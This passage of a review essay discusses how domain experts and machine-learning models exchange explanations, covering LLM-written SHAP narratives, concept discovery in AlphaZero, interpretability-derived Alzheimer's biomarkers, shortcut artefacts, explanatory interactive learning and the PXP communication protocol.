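The simplest pipeline keeps the model and explainer unchanged and uses a language model to reword the attributions. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the name, value and SHAP contribution of each important input and asked it for a short narrative. For a house, it might write that 2,090 square feet of living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. They also used GPT-4o to grade the narratives for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and measured conciseness by word count.

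With instructions alone, the narratives scored a perfect 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for fluency, meaning how well they matched the style users wanted. Adding one handwritten example raised fluency to 3.6 but cut accuracy to 3.3. Adding three more examples that had already passed the grader brought accuracy back up to 3.8, so matching the users' style lowered average accuracy only slightly.

The average includes one set of narratives, about files that might contain malware, for which accuracy was zero even with the best settings. The handwritten examples used phrases such as "the large total size", and GPT-4o probably imitated this phrasing. It had received each file's size but no information about what size was normal, so nothing in its input supported the word "large".

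The grader marked down a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom, possibly because of its safety training. It also regularly missed statements that had the right number but the wrong direction, until the team rewrote its instructions. The final version agreed with human labels in 96 per cent of 50 test cases, but the team advises further work before anybody relies on it in high-risk fields. Zytek and colleagues did not ask users to rate the narratives.

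People add unsupported claims too. One of the handwritten examples explains that a child is less likely to pass a course partly because "male students tend to be more likely to fail". A SHAP value shows only that the model lowered this child's score because of his sex, not how boys in general perform.

In the invented ward example, "A lactate of 3.1 raised the risk score by 0.12" is a fair translation of the chart. "Her high lactate raised the score" adds a comparison with a normal range, which is easy to supply and check. "Her high lactate points to infection" adds a diagnosis. If true, it is the most useful of the three sentences to a doctor, but the attribution gives no evidence for it, and the patient had a seizure, which can also raise lactate.

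Software can compare the numbers and directions in a narrative with the original attributions, but catching a causal claim in an ordinary-sounding sentence is much harder. Explingo's design allows a hospital to withhold any narrative that scores badly and show the original chart instead, but the doctor would then have to interpret "lactate +0.12" again.

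## What if the model relies on something experts have no concept for?

Rewording a chart, testing a network for irregular edges and building a concept bottleneck all depend on terms the expert already has. Doctors have no term for the pattern in the heart trace that a later version of the invented sepsis model reacts to. Calling it "irregular rhythm" would mislead the doctor, because that familiar phrase means something else.

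The doctors could try to learn the new concept, or the developers could remove the heart trace from the model and accept worse predictions. Doctors could also use the predictions without understanding them. Srinvasan and colleagues mention experts who would treat such systems like drugs with no known mechanism, which may still be effective if randomised trials support them. They accept that explanations may be unnecessary in some settings, such as triage with ARDA, a field-tested system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, where a clinician may see thousands of patients a day. Michie thought that science might benefit from accurate but opaque models, because their unexpected predictions would force scientists to find new explanations.

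Chess is a good place to look for missing concepts because players have built up its theory over centuries, the best programs are far stronger than any human, and the quality of a move is fairly easy to check. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, so a good deal of what it learned corresponds to concepts players already have.

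The overlap seems to shrink deeper inside a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different program of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers the figure dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent. The human concepts become harder to read off in those layers, though this doesn't show that new ones have replaced them.

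### Extracting a concept without a name

Concept activation vectors are built from examples of a concept that already has a name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) had no named concepts to start from, so they used AlphaZero's preferences instead.

Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that it preferred and another line that it had examined but rated lower. After each move $t$ they recorded the activity of one layer of the network, $z_t^{+}$ for the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ for the worse one. They then searched for a direction $v$ that separates the two:

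$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The constraint requires the preferred line to score at least as high along $v$ as the rejected one after every move, up to the last move, $T$. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours a direction that involves few of the network's units. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the constraint, so in practice the search must require some minimum difference. If the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Adding more rejected lines, which branch off at later moves, makes $v$ less likely to capture only noise.

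The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by using positions in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They also looked for layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, activity from a sample of AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for a sample of human positions. This difference is only a rough sign that the layer holds something missing from human play.

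Most of the resulting vectors were useless, because they applied to a single position or repeated something familiar. The team first filtered them by testing whether each concept could be taught to another machine. For each vector, they collected prototypes, positions in which that vector separated the good line from the bad one. They then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes, on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training improved the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

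The second filter measured novelty. It compared how well $k$ basic directions drawn from human games, $u_i^{h}$, and $k$ drawn from AlphaZero's games, $u_i^{a}$, could reconstruct the vector:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Bigl\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Bigr\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Bigl\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Bigr\|^2$$

A positive score means the human games reconstruct the vector less accurately. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed a further 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both. The second filter measures what people play rather than what they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but avoid in serious games would count as novel.

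### Teaching four grandmasters

The learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
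|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put it two squares further on, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's position. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, and called a related move useful but "not natural".

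The study is too small to settle much. It tested the student network against a control condition, training on random positions, but describes no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero games before taking the second test. The players may just have learned that the answer was likely to be a strange move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it, since they look for unobvious ideas anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

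Their standard error also looks too small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts once, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence for it would be weaker than reported.

There is better evidence that the vectors affect how the program plays. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports that strengthening a concept's vector inside the network improved the program's play on puzzles that matched the concept.

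Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters using only examples, without naming or describing any concept, because any description would use existing words and so resemble existing ideas. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. They later tried to describe the bishop concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, but admitted that what the two example puzzles have in common may not be obvious. Examples are enough for a chess player, who only has to find the move, but a doctor may have to justify a treatment to a colleague or a family. The colleague can't refute a concept that hasn't been stated.

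### Candidate findings from biology

In the sciences, researchers often use sparse autoencoders to search for unnamed concepts, because nobody has to specify beforehand what the features should represent. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists such attempts on models of microscope images and of epigenetics, the chemical marks that affect how genes work.

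The most developed medical example is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a January 2026 study by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that processes fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build an Alzheimer's classifier with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

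Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised the team because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, but not to fragment length.

To test the idea, Goodfire built a much simpler model that used only fragment lengths. Goodfire started with 2,478 candidate measurements and kept the 11 that were informative in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data. The model had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate cohort. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, and guessing would give 0.5. Similar models based on methylation or on estimated cell types had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54.

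With 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. Fragment length is probably better than guessing, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that it beats methylation. The final classifier scored 0.51 on data from Parkinson's patients, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's.

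Goodfire's article calls the work an early proof of concept and says that laboratory experiments would have to establish a biological mechanism. The company's *Life Sciences* marketing page goes further, calling the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Pleiades). The trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades had "demonstrated" the new class of biomarker. Goodfire says that validation in larger cohorts is under way, so for now the biomarker is a promising candidate.

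The Alzheimer's case is also easier than the chess one. Biologists already had the concept of fragment length, and cancer researchers use it in early detection, but they hadn't linked it to Alzheimer's. Because fragment length is easy to measure, Goodfire could test it without the original network. If the nine features had tracked something that no instrument measures, nobody could have built the simple model.

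*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports mixed results elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders applied to protein models have recovered well-established concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. Models of single cells have done worse, because their internal circuits reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which. Models trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newton's mechanics.

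Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability research is about "the *model*, not the *world*". Searching the orbit model's features for a law of gravity would fail because they don't contain one. Posner and colleagues want future models to learn reusable mechanisms during training, but this is still an untested proposal. Afroogh and colleagues hedge similarly, describing a model as opaque to domain experts if its underlying scientific intuitions, "if any", are unknown.

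### Discovery or artefact?

Fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because the disease changes how cells break up their DNA, or because of something about the samples, such as how long the blood stood before a laboratory processed it. Goodfire says its methods cannot distinguish these explanations. The Parkinson's result doesn't help much to separate them either, because a quirk in the handling of the Alzheimer's samples would also be useless for predicting Parkinson's.

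*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same puzzle in network security. The paper's models identify which application, such as Skype or Spotify, produced a packet of internet traffic. Most of the packet's content is encrypted, and properly encrypted bytes should look like random noise to anyone without the key. Yet the attribution maps consistently showed weight on the first bytes of the encrypted content and almost none on the rest.

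If the map is faithful, either the encryption leaks information or those first bytes are not encrypted. A network engineer might suspect that the bytes are unencrypted, because common encryption protocols put a short unencrypted header at the start of each record. Someone who knew only machine learning might instead report a security flaw. Cherepanov and colleagues advise developers to have experts confirm any interpretation before changing the model because of it.

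They also found a more serious problem outside the encrypted content. Each packet carries port numbers, which tell a computer which program should receive it. In a widely used benchmark dataset, 87 per cent of the combinations of ports and protocol occurred with only one application, so a model can identify the application from the port numbers. These combinations partly reflect how the researchers recorded the traffic and may not appear on another network.

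A neural network trained with only the internet addresses hidden was 93.6 per cent accurate. When the team also hid the ports and sequence numbers from the trained network, its accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent. A separate model given only the ports and sequence numbers reached 93.3 per cent. When the team retrained the neural network with all these fields hidden, it reached 91.1 per cent. So the first network relied heavily on the ports and sequence numbers as a shortcut, even though the packets contained enough other information to do nearly as well. The retrained network may have found a better pattern or just another shortcut.

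A model can also rely on traces of the hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other, so guessing "pneumonia" for every image from the first system and none from the second would have given an AUROC of 0.86. Networks could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

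A marker in the corner is easy to recognise as an artefact once someone points it out. A faint difference in contrast between two scanners would be much harder to recognise, because radiologists could mistake it for a subtle sign of disease that they had overlooked.

### Tests that can separate the two

Suppose nurses on the invented ward move patients they are worried about to beds with newer monitors, which leave a faint ripple in the heart trace, and the sepsis model has learned to react to that ripple. The table compares the test results we would expect if the ripple came from the body with those we would expect if it came from the monitor.

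| Test | If the ripple is a bodily sign of sepsis | If the ripple comes from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ripple from the trace and rerun the model | The risk falls | The risk falls |
| Try the model on next month's patients on the same ward | It still works | It still works |
| Ask doctors whether the ripple makes sense | They may think of a reason | They may think of a reason |
| Try the model at a hospital with one type of monitor | The ripple still predicts sepsis | The ripple predicts nothing |
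| Connect one patient to both monitors at once | The ripple appears on both | The ripple appears only on the newer one |

Only the last two tests distinguish the explanations. Removing the ripple, an intervention on the model, is a good way to find out whether the model uses the pattern, but it doesn't show where the pattern comes from. The same is true of Cherepanov and colleagues' masking test for port numbers. New data help only if they lack the suspected artefact or if it no longer correlates with the outcome. The pneumonia network did well on new patients from its own hospitals but worse at a third hospital. The expert testing that Afroogh and colleagues recommend would likewise need some outcomes from elsewhere.

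Goodfire's second cohort differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and probably sample handling, so its result is stronger evidence than a result from another 25 people in the first cohort would have been. It would still be misleading if, in both cohorts, patients' blood was handled differently from healthy volunteers' blood. A laboratory could test whether processing delays change fragment lengths by splitting each blood sample, processing the halves after different delays and comparing them.

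Even a pattern that comes from the body may not be a sign of the disease. The ripple could be the effect of a drug that doctors give when they already suspect sepsis, much as asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients because hospitals treated those with asthma more aggressively. The ripple would also appear at another hospital with the same treatment habits. To rule this out, researchers would need to look at traces from before the treatment or run an experiment that varies the treatment. In chess, such an experiment is easy, because anyone can play the strange bishop move against a strong program and see who wins.

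An expert's sense of whether a pattern is plausible cannot replace these tests. A real discovery may well look implausible at first, as when world champions found some of AlphaZero's best ideas unnatural. People are also good at finding reasons for patterns that mean nothing. It is encouraging that several of Goodfire's 11 measurements lie near genes that could plausibly play a part in Alzheimer's, but Goodfire says it has yet to show whether the DNA regions regulate those genes or have any causal role in the disease.

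In an interview for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who co-wrote a book on AlphaZero's games, gave an example of experts misjudging a model. World champion Magnus Carlsen's assistant had told Sadler about an idea that the team found by asking what AlphaZero would like. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play anything like it, and he admired the team for making a connection "where there was none". The idea may have been excellent chess, but the team's confidence that it suited AlphaZero was not evidence of how AlphaZero plays.

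A proposed label is more useful when it implies something that could turn out false. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. A language model proposes biological labels for the features, and the pipeline turns each label into a prediction that a test can contradict. The pipeline also assesses whether a feature has a consistent meaning separately from how well the language model described it, because a language model can write a plausible biological description of a meaningless feature.

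Experts are still indispensable, mainly because they know where the data came from. Cherepanov and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies Spotify by its destination port, which a network expert could recognise as a quirk of the dataset. On the sepsis ward, a nurse might remember which beds got the new monitors. She could then suggest connecting a patient to both machines, even if she can't explain the ripple.

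## How can an expert's knowledge and objections reach the model?

The nurse who remembers which beds got the new monitors and the doctor who knows about the seizure could both help correct the invented sepsis model. If the model predicts named concepts, the doctor can overrule one of them, but that changes the result for only one patient. A lasting correction has to change what the model learns from or how it learns. Srinvasan and colleagues list four things that people could alter: the data, the measure of success, the form of the model and its fitted numbers. They expect experts to influence mainly the first two, since few know enough about a model's inner workings to change the others. Even for the first two, they think experts will need a working knowledge of machine learning, or help from someone who has it, for some time.

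### Knowledge supplied before training

Drug designers use models to predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a target, how toxic it is or how well it dissolves, based on its structure. Srinivasan and colleagues report experiments in which researchers gave two kinds of neural network about 100 relations that chemists use to describe molecules. The relations defined ring structures and functional groups, which are clusters of atoms that tend to react in characteristic ways. The researchers compared each network's performance on 73 datasets with and without the relations.

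| Type of network | Better with the relations | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, which takes a fixed list of numbers | 71 | 0 | 2 |
| Graph neural network, which takes the molecule as a network of atoms and bonds | 63 | 9 | 1 |

The graph network may have had less to gain because it already receives the atoms and bonds and can identify some of the rings from them. These counts don't show how large the improvements were.

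With enough data and computing power, a network could in principle rediscover all this chemistry without help, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that both are often in short supply. They argue that experts should therefore supply what they know, even if they are unaware of the shortage, because the machine can ignore whatever is redundant. That assumption about the machine is a little optimistic. Performance fell in three of the comparisons above, and one of the two older toxicology programs also became less accurate when it received more chemical knowledge.

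The chemists' knowledge reached the networks, but a chemist can't understand the resulting models. Baskar and colleagues point out that the researchers themselves recorded this as a limitation.

Adding "recent seizure" as a sixth input to the sepsis model would be the same kind of repair. Somebody would have to find out which past patients had recent seizures, because the model can't learn how a seizure affects lactate from a column that is empty for everyone but the latest patient.

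### Correcting rules one case at a time

PEIRS, a chemical pathology system from the early 1990s, let an expert make corrections during ordinary work. It interpreted laboratory reports using a tree of rules and exceptions, and displayed the sequence of rules that led to each interpretation. The pathologist could accept the interpretation or correct it, and the system changed its rules to fit any correction.

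Suppose the sepsis alert worked this way, with the rule "if lactate is above 2 and breathing rate is above 22, sound the alarm". The doctor rejects the alarm because of the seizure. The system then adds an exception to the rule, "unless the patient had a seizure in the two hours before the blood test", without anyone having to retrain a model or write code. The next such patient doesn't set off the alarm.

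According to Baskar and colleagues, PEIRS started with about 200 rules and had 950 after some 120 working days. A pathologist with no programming experience added them all through such corrections. PEIRS was then interpreting about 500 reports a day and getting both the interpretation and the reasons right about 92 per cent of the time. Srinvasan and colleagues say it was in routine use for about four years and eventually had about 2,000 rules. A commercial successor had interpreted reports for about 7 million patients by 2013 and stayed in use until October 2022. I know of no better evidence that experts' objections can reach a working system and keep improving it.

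The method required the pathologist to choose the relevant features at the start and to build any later ones only from those. If two patients need different interpretations but have the same values for those features, no rule can separate them. For example, a doctor using the rule-based alert could write the seizure exception only if someone had included seizures as a feature.

PEIRS also couldn't form its own rules, so it could never suggest anything the pathologist didn't already believe. It helped by directing attention to possible problems in data that often included more than 50 series of measurements, many with gaps.

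### Marking a wrong reason

Neural networks do form their own hypotheses, but they have no rules to which an expert could attach an exception. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) lets a person look at a prediction and its explanation and mark the parts of the input that should not have mattered. Further training then penalises the model for relying on them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wrote the penalty into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

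$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards right answers and the second rewards right reasons:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ runs over the training cases, $d$ over the inputs and $k$ over the possible answers. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct answer for case $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to $k$ in that case. The term $L_{\text{answers}}$ grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In $L_{\text{reasons}}$, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked input $d$ as irrelevant in case $n$ and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that input. The last term keeps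 the fitted numbers $\theta$ small. Ross and colleagues advise setting $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms are about the same size.

Suppose the invented sepsis patient does not have sepsis, and the doctor marks her lactate as irrelevant. Her risk rises from 0.27 to 0.34 as lactate goes from 2.2 to 3.1, a slope of about 0.078. With only two possible answers, the expression in brackets is 0.078 × (1/0.34 − 1/0.66), or about 0.11, and its square is 0.012. For this patient $L_{\text{answers}}$ is −log 0.66, or 0.42, so a $\lambda_1$ of about 34 would make the first two terms equal. Training can then lower the loss by flattening the lactate curve near her values. Oddly, when there are only two answers, the bracket in this version of the penalty is zero at a risk of exactly 0.5, however steep the curve is.

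Ross and colleagues penalise a model for relying on inputs that experts have marked as irrelevant. They don't reward reliance on relevant inputs, because a good model may respond only weakly to a relevant input in many cases, and nobody knows in advance how strong the response should be. They use a penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs because experts' marks can be wrong.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied a version of this loss to images of healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves, which recorded many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. A network told the two apart with 99 per cent accuracy, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Saliency maps showed that it was relying on the agar, the gel on which the pieces of leaf lay. The researchers marked the background as irrelevant,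 retrained the network, and tested the original and retrained networks on images with the usual background and on images with the background replaced.

| Test images | Accuracy without feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average value of whole images | 50% | 82% |

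Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. A team that tested only on the original kind of image would have concluded that the expert's feedback had made the network worse. The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images of the leaves, where accuracy fell from 89 to 87 per cent and the network still relied partly on the background.

Schramowski and colleagues describe another method that works with any type of model. For each part of the input that the expert marks as irrelevant, the software adds copies of the case to the training data, with the same label but random values in that part. They tested it on pictures of clothing in which decoy pixels revealed the label in the training images but not in the test images. Test accuracy was 48 per cent without corrections, 82 per cent with one copy per training image and 85 per cent with three. A program made the corrections in place of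 a human user, and they were always right and complete.

Lactate is usually a good reason for the answer, whereas decoy pixels and agar never are. If the sepsis model has no input for seizures, it can't distinguish the seizure patient from an infected patient with the same readings. Penalising its use of lactate for one of them makes it less sensitive to lactate for both, and randomised copies would do the same. When an input is misleading only because the model lacks some other fact, the doctor needs to supply that fact, since marking the input as irrelevant would do harm.

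It is also hard to tell whether the model has learned the expert's reason. A new saliency map is weak evidence, because training may have reduced what the map measures without removing the model's dependence on what the expert objected to. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) therefore tests models on other datasets that follow the same classification rule as the training data, where models trained with the expert's reasons almost always did best. Replacing the leaf backgrounds was a similar test, because it changed the images, not just the explanation.

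Some experts can't say what the right reason for a prediction would be, but would recognise it. For them, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models, each penalised for relying on what the earlier ones relied on most, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. The expert then chooses among several accurate models that use different reasons. Marking examples can also take a lot of time. In one artificial task, they needed about 1,000 marked examples to switch a network from one rule to another, but only 50 when every batch of training data included some.

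Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found that people generally corrected a model's explanations well, and that the order in which they saw its successes and mistakes had only a small and inconsistent effect on their corrections. In two experiments with 713 people, participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed what an image classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier didn't exist, so the researchers could control when its mistakes appeared.

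This is reassuring about order, but Pesenti and colleagues chose faces because finding one takes little specialist knowledge. Explanations that require expert judgment are harder to correct. The two radiologists who reviewed the Covid system refuted different sets of explanations, and training on both sets of objections could give a model conflicting corrections.

### When does a message count as understood?

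Michie set out his three classes of learning system in 1988. A weak system only has to improve its performance as it sees more data. A strong system must also communicate what it has learned in symbols that people can understand. An ultra-strong system must also teach people, so that their own performance improves. Thompson's chess table would not count as strong, while a program that taught grandmasters to win the ending would count as ultra-strong. None of the classes requires a machine to understand anything a person tells it.

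Srinvasan and colleagues tried to cover both directions with four "intelligibility axioms". Each axiom describes an event from which an observer may infer that a recipient found a message intelligible.

| If this happens | Then this is intelligible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine uses a person's knowledge to improve its performance | The knowledge, to the machine | The networks that gained from chemical relations |
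| The machine refutes a person's explanation | The explanation, to the machine | A laboratory robot that found a gap in a human account of yeast metabolism |
| A person refutes the machine's explanation | The explanation, to the person | The radiologist who said that the Covid system had missed an opacification |
| A person uses the machine's explanation to improve her performance | The explanation, to the person | People who predicted better, under some conditions, after seeing rules that a program had learned |

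The radiologist refuted 13 X-ray explanations, calling five incomplete and eight incorrect. According to the axioms, all 13 were intelligible to him. The axioms don't establish whether the 17 he accepted were also intelligible to him.

The Covid system had no way to use any of the radiologist's 13 objections. Srinivasan and colleagues think nothing would exhaust an expert's patience faster than a machine that repeats the same mistake on the same kind of case. They would have the radiologist mark the overlooked area on the image. The machine would then either convince him that he is wrong or change its model.

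### A protocol for exchanges in both directions

The same team, joined by Baskar, turned these ideas into a communication protocol called PXP. It treats the person and the machine as two agents of the same kind. Each has a current hypothesis and a record of the predictions and explanations it has received, including who sent them. Each can predict, explain, learn, and judge whether two predictions match or two explanations agree.

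A session concerns one case, such as one patient. Every message contains a tag, the case, a prediction and an explanation. The tag INIT opens the session and TERM closes it. In between, the recipient compares the sender's prediction and explanation with its own and picks a tag.

| | The explanations agree | The explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
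| The predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

Where the table gives two options, the recipient first tries to learn from the message. If its new prediction and explanation both fit the sender's, it sends REVISE. Otherwise, it sends REFUTE and restates its own view.

Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility using only the tags that agents send. A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents. Adapting Michie's terms, they call a machine strongly intelligible for a person if every session is one-way intelligible for her. They call it ultra-strongly intelligible if she also sends REVISE at least once, since she has then learned something.

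The definitions assume that the agents are "compatible", meaning they always give the same verdict on whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Without this, a session could loop. Even compatible agents could refute each other forever, so the final version limits how often they can repeat a tag. Compatibility is easy to arrange when explanations are logical rules a program can compare. For explanations in ordinary language, Baskar and colleagues expect that deciding what counts as agreement may require training another model.

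### The sepsis alert as an exchange

Suppose the invented model now has an input for recent seizures, but nobody has filled it in yet for this patient. The doctor agrees that her blood pressure and breathing warrant a check for sepsis, but thinks the seizure explains her lactate level.

| Sender | Tag | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | INIT | Alarm, risk 0.34 | Mainly high lactate |
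| Doctor | REFUTE | Alarm | The seizure explains the lactate. The worrying signs are low blood pressure and fast breathing. |
| Model | REVISE | Alarm, risk 0.31 | Mainly low blood pressure and fast breathing |
| Doctor | RATIFY | Alarm | The same |
| Model | TERM | Alarm, risk 0.31 | The same |

After the doctor's reply, the system records the seizure and retrains the model. Lactate and the seizure together now add 0.04 to the risk, blood pressure adds 0.11, breathing rate 0.06 and heart rate 0.05, while temperature subtracts 0.01. Added to the average risk of 0.06, these give a predicted risk of 0.31, still above the alarm threshold. The session is two-way intelligible because the model has sent a REVISE, the doctor has sent a RATIFY, and neither has sent a REJECT.

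REVISE covers most of the work. One patient's record is seldom enough to train a model on seizures, so the data scientists would also need past patients' seizure histories. The hospital would probably want to test the retrained model before using it, and the patient might have gone home by then.

Now suppose the doctor thinks the alarm itself is wrong, as she did when she first met this patient. Her prediction and explanation both differ from the model's, so the table requires her to send REJECT. The session is then not intelligible for her, even though she understood the chart just as well as before and her objection matters more.

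Baskar and colleagues don't follow this rule strictly. In the X-ray test, they tag three cases as REFUTE in which the radiologist thought the prediction was wrong and the explanation incomplete. They reserve REJECT for the two cases where he called both wrong and gave no clarification. This tagging is more sensible but departs from their own table.

### Trials with language models

Language models can take objections in ordinary words, so an expert doesn't have to translate them into rules or masks. Mestha and colleagues (2025, workshop paper) built a version of the protocol for a person and a language model. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of communication protocols for AI agents, describes how their scheduling program calls on the person and the model in turn, stores each message in a shared database, and gives it to the other party as context for the reply.

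The trials covered radiology and drug design. In controlled experiments, a database replaced the expert, which made the sessions repeatable. The uncontrolled experiments involved people, including the two chemists who discussed drug molecules with a language model. Mestha and colleagues conclude that the protocol can detect one-way and two-way intelligibility between people and language models.

The chemists' results also show a weakness in the definition. If a chemist ratifies every message in a session, the session automatically counts as one-way intelligible for that chemist, and the less expert chemist had more such sessions. The language model was therefore more intelligible, judging by those sessions alone, to the chemist who was less able to spot its mistakes.

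*Engineering Systems for Data Analysis Using Interactive Structured Inductive Programming* (Surana, Srinivasan and Bain, 2025) measured whether the exchange led to a better product. A software engineer used a variant of the protocol with GPT-4 to write programs for two scientific projects, one predicting properties of galaxies from measurements of their light and the other identifying proteins that kill microbes. GPT-4 first proposed a diagram dividing the analysis into steps, each with a description and conditions that had to hold before and after it. Once the engineer had ratified the diagram, GPT-4 wrote code and an explanation for each step, which the engineer ratified or refuted.

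For comparison, the same engineer gave GPT-4 free-form feedback over a similar number of exchanges, without the diagram or the tags. Teams of two or three engineers had built the original programs by hand. Lower numbers mean smaller errors.

| Task | Protocol | Free-form feedback | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of star formation | 0.030 | 0.357 | 0.164 |
| Dust luminosity | 0.022 | 0.195 | 0.114 |
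| Mass of stars | 0.020 | 0.149 | 0.058 |
| Identifying the proteins | 0.024 | No working program | 0.021 |

The galaxy program took 16 exchanges and the protein program 26. The differences are large, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the protocol contributed, because the free-form version lacked both the diagram and the tags. Breaking a long program into checked steps might account for the differences by itself. The engineer was also experienced, and Surana and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's first author had worked on the original programs. They leave for future work the question of whether astronomers or biochemists could use the tool without an engineer.

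Their variant fixes the problem with REJECT by letting an engineer who disagrees with both the program and its explanation send REFUTE. In these trials, the engineer could not reject anything until six messages had passed. On the ward, the variant would let the doctor who thinks the alarm is wrong object and get a reply.

In this variant, however, the engineer never sends REVISE. GPT-4 could change its program in response to the engineer, but the protocol could not record that the engineer had learned something from GPT-4. Likewise, in PEIRS and explanatory interactive learning, the expert can correct the machine but the machine never refutes the expert.

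### How far the criteria can be trusted

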